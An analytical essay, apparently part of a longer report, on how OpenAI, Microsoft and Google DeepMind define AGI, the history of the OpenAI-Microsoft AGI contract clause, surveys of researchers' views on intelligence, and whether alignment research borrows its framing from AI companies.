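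In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could raise money from investors while capping their returns. Two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, explained the change in a blog post. *The OpenAI Mission* repeated the economic definition and linked their aims to the founding vision of AI, quoting the proposal for the 1956 workshop. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so AGI now marked the limit of what Microsoft was buying. The contract, which became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies, used the charter's definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

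Documents from the lawsuit suggest that Microsoft was paying for a method and a cloud customer when it invested in OpenAI, and accepted the definition that came with them. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of these documents, but the record is partial because Musk's side selected them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models had looked more promising than other approaches. The chief technology officer feared that Google was far ahead, and the finance chief expected the main financial return to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, described proposing a different project to OpenAI, "extending human intellect with AI", and sensing little interest, but Microsoft still invested the next year.

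A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. According to a report by the news site The Information, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report and adds that the systems would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. If that is right, the profit threshold was added to the old definition and did not replace it, so a narrow product as lucrative as the iPhone would not have qualified.

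The $100 billion threshold came from the caps on investors' returns, not from an estimate of what an intelligent machine would earn. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion by then, set a target return of $92 billion. The two sums are close, which suggests that the threshold protected the return Microsoft was counting on, though this is an inference.

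Microsoft had reason to want protection against an early declaration of AGI. Until 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and a declaration by its board would have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to GeekWire. Accounts differ on this penalty, as a source told The Information that Microsoft would keep access to anything developed by 2030, AGI or not. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. A profit condition would have made such a declaration much harder, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

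### The panel and the end of the clause

The two companies renegotiated in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft secured a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI and rights to its models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI got Microsoft's support for its restructuring, which it needed to raise more capital.

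A large sum still depended on the panel, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the share at about 20%. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $20 billion, that is roughly $4 billion a year. An early verdict would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticizes the companies for not disclosing the panel's criteria or members.

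In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, new terms made the definition irrelevant to the payments between them. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft for the company's customers, both concluded that the clause was gone. Declaring AGI will no longer stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider and knows the most it will owe Microsoft.

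| Document | Test for AGI | Who judges | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not stated | OpenAI's promise to help a rival |
| Contract, 2019 | Almost the same words | OpenAI | Which technology Microsoft can license |
| Agreement, 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI | Microsoft's access to later models, on some accounts |
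| Agreement, October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then a panel | Revenue payments, exclusivity and access to research methods |
| Agreement, April 2026 | None in the announced terms | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

AGI may remain a condition in other contracts. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

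### Why a contract needs a threshold

When a contract pays out on an event, both sides must be able to tell whether the event has happened, especially if one of them would profit from saying it has. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. Early bonds had vague terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane lasted five years. Later bonds used triggers such as the wind speed at a named location. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie payments to regulatory approval by a certain date.

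OpenAI and Microsoft needed a test for AGI that an accountant could check, so the $100 billion profit figure is poor evidence that either company believed intelligence to be a kind of profitability. Their 2025 agreement also relied on a measurable quantity. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits measured in computing power.

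Researchers can work for a long time without precisely defining a concept, and may be better off doing so. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of privacy, where scholars have argued that disagreement over the term's meaning is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Settling on a definition of "intelligence" early because it is convenient to measure could end debate on the questions that divide Chollet from Brooks. It would be harmful to treat meeting a contract's threshold for AGI as a scientific finding about intelligence.

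Company leaders seem to separate their public remarks about AGI from its contractual definition. Late in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Unlike a claim under the contract, his remark did not have to satisfy a panel. The revenue payments continued, and the joint statement of February 2026 described them as unchanged.

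### Companies do not share one conception

OpenAI has used several definitions of AGI at once. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that also appeared on the company's mission page. That definition would include abilities with no commercial value. In 2024 the company was using a five-tier scale. Fortune (2024) reported that systems at the fourth tier can help with inventions and those at a further tier can do the work of an organisation. By August 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term". He and OpenAI's chief scientist have since set a goal of building an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that means when the time comes.

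Microsoft's Nadella dismissed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as a test instead. At that rate the economy would double in just over seven years. The test measures AI's effects, so a very capable system could fail it because regulators were slow or factories took time to build.

Google DeepMind's approach is more academic. *Levels of AGI* (2023), led by Meredith Ringel Morris and co-authored by Shane Legg, separates performance from generality. A system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the median of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. Each level can apply to one narrow task or to a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors of the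 time as Emerging AGI. They exclude physical tasks and judge systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them.

"Levels of AGI" objects to the definition in OpenAI's charter because some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. The paper adds that a capable system might produce little economic value because its owners held it back for legal or ethical reasons. If a system outperformed the median skilled adult at nearly every mental task, but no government allowed anyone to sell it, it would be at least Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale. It would add nothing to world growth, and lawyers could dispute whether it had the "ability" to earn $100 billion.

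In 2026 Google DeepMind moved closer to psychology with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including attention, memory, learning and social cognition, and compares a system's results on each with the range among human adults. This approach is close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues but far from Legg's own earlier definition with Hutter, which made no reference to humans.

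Companies therefore disagree about which achievements count, and sometimes about whether the term is useful. Most of these definitions judge a system by its performance or results, usually in comparison with people. None requires the system to use symbols or have a body. This fits the hypothesis that companies favour conceptions of intelligence they can build, measure and sell, but Legg and Hutter were already judging systems by performance alone in 2007, three years before Legg helped found DeepMind.

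### Tests of paid work

A definition is more likely to influence researchers once it becomes a test they can run. OpenAI's GDPval (2025), named after gross domestic product, comes close to turning the charter's definition into such a test. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

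OpenAI chose the occupations largely by their share of total wages, and included only those whose work is mostly digital. Wages therefore determine which abilities matter, much as program length does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Caring for one's own parents does not count because it is unpaid, and neither does bricklaying, because it is physical work.

GDPval also tests tasks, while the charter's definition refers to work. An accountant has to find out what a client needs, notice that a document is missing and correct the result after a complaint, but a GDPval task comes with its instructions and files. Results also depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them, a month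 after GDPval had put the best model near parity with experts. Both results predate today's models, and the two tests used different models and standards. Still, the phrase "economically valuable work" was evidently loose enough to support the impression that AI was close to expert level or far from it.

Hendrycks helped create the Remote Labor Index while arguing that economic measures should be kept separate from general intelligence. Someone can measure how well AI does paid work out of concern for jobs, without accepting that intelligence consists of the ability to do such work.

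### Reaching academic work

Company definitions of AGI do appear in academic papers, but often because the papers are criticizing them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss OpenAI's charter and *Levels of AGI* to argue against pursuing AGI at all. Hendrycks and colleagues depart from the economic approach, and Aguilera Briones treats it as one of several rival definitions. Anyone counting citations would record all of this as influence. It is influence in the sense that academics are spending time on a company's wording, but it doesn't mean they agree with it.

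Better evidence of adoption would be papers that use a company's definition without defending it, or grant calls that require applicants to show progress toward meeting it. A handful of known examples can't establish how common either is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues assert that the vast majority of references to AGI, in both research papers and marketing, uncritically repeat claims about it. They give examples but no count, and repeating a claim about AGI is different from adopting one company's definition.

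Prizes are a more direct route, because entrants have to work on the sponsor's terms. Google DeepMind accompanied its 2026 framework with a public contest that offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the framework's ten abilities, including learning and social cognition. Here company money paid for work on abilities that existing benchmarks neglect. Supporters of the prize competition for Chollet's ARC puzzles likewise see it as a way to draw people towards neglected ideas. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that in practice the puzzles become one more benchmark on which people chase record scores, encouraged by media attention.

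### The case against AGI as the main goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues presented their argument at ICML in 2025. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. Two of these are directly relevant to company influence.

They call the first the "goal lottery", after Hooker's hardware lottery. A goal wins this lottery when people adopt it because of luck or incentives, even though it lacks scientific, engineering or social merit. Their leading example is OpenAI's definition, which reduces a complicated choice about what to build to economic value. A company that needs revenue has an obvious incentive to do this. They give chasing benchmark records as another example.

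The OpenAI contract supports part of this account, since investors' profit caps plainly determined the $100 billion figure. But a goal can suit someone's interests and still have merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the economic definition contentious, which is weaker than saying it lacks merit. Their historical example, the long neglect of deep learning, is about a choice between methods, and researchers on both sides could have had the same goal.

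The second trap, "presuming value-neutrality", is to present a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical judgements. The idea builds on Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's point that deciding which abilities count as intelligence is a value judgement. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which gives more weight to simple environments. That choice ranks some abilities above others, even though it is expressed mathematically.

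This criticism applies less to OpenAI's charter, where the emphasis on paid work is explicit. A reader who thinks caring for a relative matters as much as writing advertisements can immediately see what to object to. This may make company definitions easier to argue with than academic ones, at least until someone turns them into a score and people forget how the tasks were chosen.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace AGI with many specific goals and spread resources, including compute, more evenly among them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as hard to measure as AGI, and OpenAI already claims it. The sentence in its charter that defines AGI also gives the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

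The paper also illustrates why researchers' views shouldn't be inferred from their funding. Two of its 16 authors worked at Google, and a US National Science Foundation programme run with Amazon provided some of the funding.

### Replies

Defenders of AGI as a goal can argue that a large field needs some common direction. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of a unifying vision and accept that consensus is sometimes crucial, as in responding to climate change. Also, if compute were spread evenly, ideas that prove useful only at large scale might never get a big enough test. But a goal coordinates people only as far as they understand it in the same way. OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract in 2019 without agreeing on a test for AGI, and the vagueness probably helped them reach a deal. Six years later, control over that test was one of the issues in the restructuring talks,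 which took nearly a year.

Another reply is that economic tests are concrete, unlike Υ, which nobody can compute. Anyone can check whether an expert preferred a model's legal brief, and this makes claims about AI and jobs easier to refute. However, this advantage applies more to particular tests such as GDPval than to the charter's definition. Reuters lists questions the definition leaves open, including what "most" means, how to value jobs whose worth is hard to price, and whether a system counts if the law delays its use.

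Improved definitions might also avoid the traps. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that *Levels of AGI* partly does this, because it separates disagreements about goals from those about predictions and risks, and borrows the idea of agreed levels from standards for self-driving cars. But they argue that the term AGI now carries so much hype that no careful definition can contain it. They offer no test of this prediction about how journalists, investors and researchers will behave.

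The companies did not invent the idea of AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it in the following decade, before OpenAI existed. The economic definition also has an academic precedent. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson of Stanford proposed replacing Turing's test of conversation with an "employment test" of whether machines could do the jobs that people are paid to do. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a similar idea central to the company's mission, and the company then had the money to build systems, and eventually a benchmark, around it.

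## What researchers themselves mean by intelligence

Researchers can quote a company's definition of AGI without believing it, so finding out what they believe requires asking them. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which abilities they associate with the word "intelligence" and whether systems such as ChatGPT have them.

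Højer and colleagues collected 303 complete responses to their survey between November 2024 and January 2025. They recruited people through Bluesky, LinkedIn, research groups they knew and seven mailing lists covering language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. Of the respondents, 240 worked or studied at universities and 59 worked in industry, with some in both. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many stopped after the opening background questions. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers who volunteer for such a survey find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence.

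### The criteria

Respondents could select any number of criteria from a list. The table gives the ten that came with a working definition.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (making sense of new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
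| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

The top two criteria are closer to Chollet's conception of intelligence than to a list of jobs a system can do. Achieving goals, which Højer and colleagues defined to include optimising for specific tasks, came eighth. Few respondents shared Brooks's view that intelligence needs a body. 62% said that no adequate test of intelligence exists. The most popular test, chosen by 37%, was one of generalisation, in which the test data differ from the training data. Most respondents rejected average scores on collections of benchmarks as a measure of intelligence, although many of their colleagues publish such scores. The performance view therefore seems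 stronger in the literature than in researchers' beliefs.

However, the list of criteria did not include economic value, so respondents could not choose it. Højer and colleagues expect their respondents would be sceptical of OpenAI's reported profit threshold, but did not ask them about it. Thirty-five respondents added their own criteria, especially social and emotional traits.

Researchers may also agree less about generalisation than they appear to, because many mean much less by the word than Chollet does. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have understood the criteria differently. They also drew the criteria largely from definitions that Legg and Hutter had collected, and the resulting list suited some views better than others. One respondent, who objected to the concept of intelligence because of its origins in eugenics and racism, could not leave the question blank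 and "chose some, but under duress".

Højer and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors in the criteria for intelligence that researchers selected. If working for a company changed how people conceive of intelligence, we would expect a difference. But with only 59 people from industry, the gap on a criterion that half of the academics selected would have to be roughly 14 percentage points to reach significance. The survey would miss a true gap of 20 points about one time in five. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large difference, but not against a small one.

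### Who calls language models intelligent

Among respondents, 29% agreed that current language-model systems are intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. When respondents judged the intelligence of a list of animals and machines, current chatbots came between ants and amoebas.

Researchers' views on whether current systems are intelligent varied much more by career stage than their criteria for intelligence did. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs called current systems intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. Junior and senior researchers seem to agree on what intelligence requires but not on whether the models have it.

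About 48 respondents (16.2%) said they aimed to create technology that would meet their own notion of intelligence. Respondents could choose several goals, and more wanted to add to scientific knowledge (72.5%) or make something practically useful (58.1%). The true share may be lower than 16.2%, because people with a special interest in intelligence were probably more likely to take part.

Those who did want to build intelligent technology were more likely to call current models intelligent, though the association is modest (0.21 on a scale from 0, none, to 1, perfect). People impressed by ChatGPT may decide that intelligent machines are a realistic goal, or people who have committed their careers to that goal may be quicker to see progress towards it. Companies that pursue AGI may also hire people who share the aim, and so end up with staff who think more highly of the models than other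 researchers do. Højer and colleagues do not report how many of the 48 worked for companies, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Doubts about scaling

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, which it published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were corporate researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

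The 76% total could hide a big difference between sectors. Suppose everyone answered the question and none of the corporate researchers were doubters. Then 94% of the other respondents would be doubters. Industry employed 68% of US-based AI researchers in 2019, by Akcigit and colleagues' broad count, and if the survey had matched that proportion, the share of doubters would have been about 30% instead of 76%. Nothing suggests that the split is that extreme, but the 76% mostly describes academics, who are least exposed to company influence.

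The question's wording is also ambiguous. AAAI asked about scaling current AI approaches in general, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the answers as being about large language models. A respondent who expected a language model combined with other existing techniques to reach AGI could have answered either way, depending on what they thought "scaling" covered.

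AAAI also asked about goals. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. Like the 16.2% in Højer and colleagues' survey, this suggests that most researchers have not made AGI their main goal. But the two options overlap. OpenAI could endorse the first without giving up AGI, since its charter promises AGI that benefits everyone.

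### Diversity of approaches

Several of AAAI's survey questions concerned whether the field needs more than one approach. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. In the section on reasoning, 76.9% rated integrating learning and reasoning methods as very important. AAAI also found that 61.8% thought at least half of a system's techniques would need to be symbolic for it to reason like a human.

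The meaning of "half" is unclear here, because a program could use a neural network for nearly all its computation and a few symbolic rules for every final decision. Respondents also chose which parts of the survey to answer, and only slightly over 55% answered the part on reasoning. The 61.8% who gave this answer were therefore about 160 people, a third of the full sample, although The Decoder described it as the view of over 60% of researchers.

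Self-selection had an even larger effect on the questions about embodiment, which 31% of respondents chose to answer. Three quarters of them agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but those who agreed made up only 23% of everyone surveyed. AAAI warns about this bias, which can make a minority view look like a consensus. In Højer and colleagues' survey, where everyone saw the same list, 23% considered embodiment relevant to intelligence. The two figures match by coincidence, since the surveys asked different questions.

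Many respondents also evidently see symbols as a good way to build a reasoning machine, but not as part of the definition of reasoning. Most wanted a large symbolic component, yet only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results.

Some researchers are acting on these doubts by combining neural networks with symbolic methods, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a surge in papers on the approach since about 2021. Many supporters want to escape what they consider an unhealthy monopoly of neural networks. IBM backs neurosymbolic AI as a path to AGI, so at least one large company is funding an alternative to scaling alone.

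### Newer surveys

Both surveys predate the capability gains of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Researchers who doubted in early 2025 that language models could generalise or reason may well have changed their minds since, perhaps while keeping the same criteria.

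More recent surveys mostly ask for forecasts. The largest continuing effort, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions the same experts repeatedly over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of its forecasts predicted far less progress than company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts had clearly not adopted the companies' expectations wholesale, though Todd's evidence suggests they might have forecast better if they had.

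Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the median forecast for AGI was 2050 in a wave of the panel held in April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. This is close to the economic conception that companies favour. The organisers need a definition precise enough to score the forecasts, much as OpenAI and Microsoft needed one for a contract. An expert can use this definition to make a forecast while thinking that intelligence is something else, so we can't infer from the 2050 median what the panel takes intelligence to be.

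Small changes in a question can also alter the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of such forecasts, notes that researchers gave substantially different answers when asked about "full automation" instead of human-level machine intelligence. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes the panel's wording, arguing that even the slowest of three scenarios for 2030 described something close to AGI, which left no suitable option for people who expected much less.

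Researchers' opinions about the pace of AI development may have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a late 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AAAI's survey, 70% had opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. But the two surveys had different samples and questions, and a researcher can want to slow AI down whatever they mean by intelligence.

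### Working on an approach without believing in it

By 2025, large language models had become the most common topic at the main machine learning conferences, yet most respondents to both surveys doubted that such systems were intelligent or that more scaling would produce AGI. One explanation is that researchers follow resources without changing their minds. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers think language models are the best path to intelligence. If grants, computing power and jobs go mainly to language model research, 90 of the 100 may end up working on it. A count of papers would suggest near-unanimity, even though 60 of those 90 would rather work on something else, or at least expect something else to work. If the resources shifted to other approaches, much of the research would probably follow.

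That would mean companies influence what many researchers work on more than what they believe. This could still do lasting damage to rival approaches, because an idea makes no progress if nobody works on it, even if many people privately favour it.

Researchers may have reasons other than money to work on something they doubt, though. A linguist may study language models to expose their weaknesses, and an engineer may find them useful for translation and have no interest in AGI. Most of Højer and colleagues' respondents wanted to advance knowledge or build useful things, and work on language models offers many ways to do both. A survey could separate these motives from the influence of resources by asking people what they would study if every approach had the same funding and computing power, but Højer and colleagues did not ask this. The doubters and the people writing the papers may also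 be largely different people, which can't be checked because anonymous survey answers can't be matched to publication records.

Beliefs in the field could change even if no individual is persuaded. If today's students keep their present views and replace their seniors, the share of senior researchers who call language models intelligent would rise from 23% to 56%. However, the students who hold this view may become more sceptical with age, or the sceptics among the students may be more likely to stay in research. Companies could contribute to any such shift by supplying the systems students learn on.

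Telling these possibilities apart would require asking the same people about intelligence repeatedly over several years. Comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, language researchers split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Two years later, only 36% of respondents to a survey by Højer and colleagues listed understanding as something that current models lack. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change of opinion, but the two surveys had different respondents and different questions. An unticked box is also weak evidence of belief, since 47% of Højer and colleagues' respondents left embodiment unticked even though systems like ChatGPT have no body.

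## Whether alignment research takes its framing from AI companies

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, or aims that are good. A few companies own the most capable systems these researchers could study, and employ many of the researchers. Critics charge that alignment research has adopted the companies' assumptions as a result. They say alignment researchers treat intelligence as optimisation by a single general model, assume that companies will build that model, and favour problems that arise before its release. Someone who accepts these assumptions can criticise a company harshly without questioning its main plan.

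### The charge

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case about optimisation. It reviews 94 papers on "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on utility maximisation, the economic idea that a rational agent picks whatever scores highest on its own scale of preferences.

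The usual method starts with people comparing pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Further training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. The reward model will score the blunt answer about 0.85 higher, because a gap of that size corresponds to a 70% chance that a rater prefers it, and training will push the language model towards bluntness for everyone. The 30 raters who disagreed narrow the gap but don't reverse it. Smart and colleagues object that this reduces complex ideas, which differ between cultures, to binary choices. In their sample, 91% of papers did not say which group's values an AI system should follow. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast,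 acknowledged that they had aligned a model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Smart and colleagues' choice of sample made some of these results almost inevitable. They started from four influential papers on learning from human preferences, all with authors at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. They collected 576 papers that cited these four and kept those mainly about values. Researchers who build on a method for maximising reward will usually maximise reward too, as Smart and colleagues concede. The sample excludes alignment researchers who use other methods and cite none of the four papers. It is better evidence that a company's vocabulary has spread. Smart and colleagues name ten papers that used a dataset released by Anthropic or adopted its formula that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

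Some of the percentages are also unreliable. Smart and colleagues report that readers of the same paper agreed about 85% of the time, but the rates they list for 15 questions average 70%. Readers agreed on 84% of judgements about utility maximisation, but on only 51% of those about whether a paper treated values as fixed.

Strictly, the study is about conceptions of value rather than intelligence. Engineers can train systems to maximise reward without accepting Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

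Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the goal of AGI itself. In a 2024 paper, they trace much of the drive to build it to a group of movements, including transhumanism, that they say grew out of twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that its proponents use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to work on defined tasks instead. A team that builds a translation program can list what the program should do and test it, but nobody can list everything that people might ask of a general system. If Gebru and Torres are right, researchers who try to align AGI are trying to make safe something that nobody should build.

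The historical argument and the argument about accountability can be judged separately. An idea's origins don't determine whether it is correct, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether Gebru and Torres's label for these movements explains anything about Silicon Valley. Their point about accountability is easier to check. Smart and colleagues cite the European Parliament, which chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

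### What companies and universities study

If companies steer safety research, they should favour different topics from universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading US universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by searching a research index for terms such as "language model" and adding papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for the paper and its citations among those institutions.

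By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers averaging 78 citations each, and the universities produced 3,578 averaging 22. These figures cover all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The averages varied widely among companies. Microsoft's papers averaged 32 citations, close to the University of Washington's 30, while OpenAI's averaged 278. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities, even though the data did not include an OpenAI paper with about 13,000.

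Universities led in citations on ethics and bias, while the companies' lead was greatest in testing and in alignment, which here means adjusting a model after its initial training. This adjustment also makes a model more useful to customers, and Smart and colleagues quote a complaint that alignment often becomes "product development in disguise". The testing papers mostly concerned models before release, and by rough estimates from two language models, only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use.

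Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight risky uses and problems. Converting their counts into rates gives a more mixed picture:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
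| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including false statements | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and other effects on behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 5 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote less than universities about medicine, misinformation and finance, but roughly twice as much about accuracy. Overall, 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered any of these subjects. Word searches can miss relevant papers, but universities seem to neglect deployed systems nearly as much as companies do, so commercial interests can't be the whole explanation. Academics may avoid studying deployed systems because companies keep the records of how people use their products.

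Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%). They appear less committed to research on AI's ethical, legal and social effects. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) found that 34.5% of the firms that published AI research between 2010 and 2022 had published any on these effects. Corporate papers on the subject covered fewer topics than academic ones and mentioned moral and environmental concerns less often, though some leading firms published as many of these papers as elite universities. How committed companies appear to safety probably depends on whether the term includes making a model follow instructions.

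### The split between safety and ethics

These differences in topic resemble the division between safety researchers, who mostly study how to control capable systems, and ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for terms typical of each community. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. Of these, about 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% both.

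Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisier sign of contact between researchers. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between people in the same camp. If researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of camp, the figure would have been about half.

The method produces part of this gap because it labels authors by their papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, which does not correct for this. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both kinds of term, so the camps are less separate than they appear from the headline figure.

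The paper also describes contact between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. But shuffling the labels in the same network still gave 53%, so most of the concentration exists because a few people have a great many co-authors.

Roytburg and Miller did not record employers, so their data can't show whether companies caused the split. They describe disagreements that could sustain it without company money. Critics of safety research argue that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Critics of ethics research reply that engineers can't easily turn a call for justice into a change to a model. Companies may find the second argument convenient, since a problem they can fix inside a model does not require them to change their business.

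### Which came first

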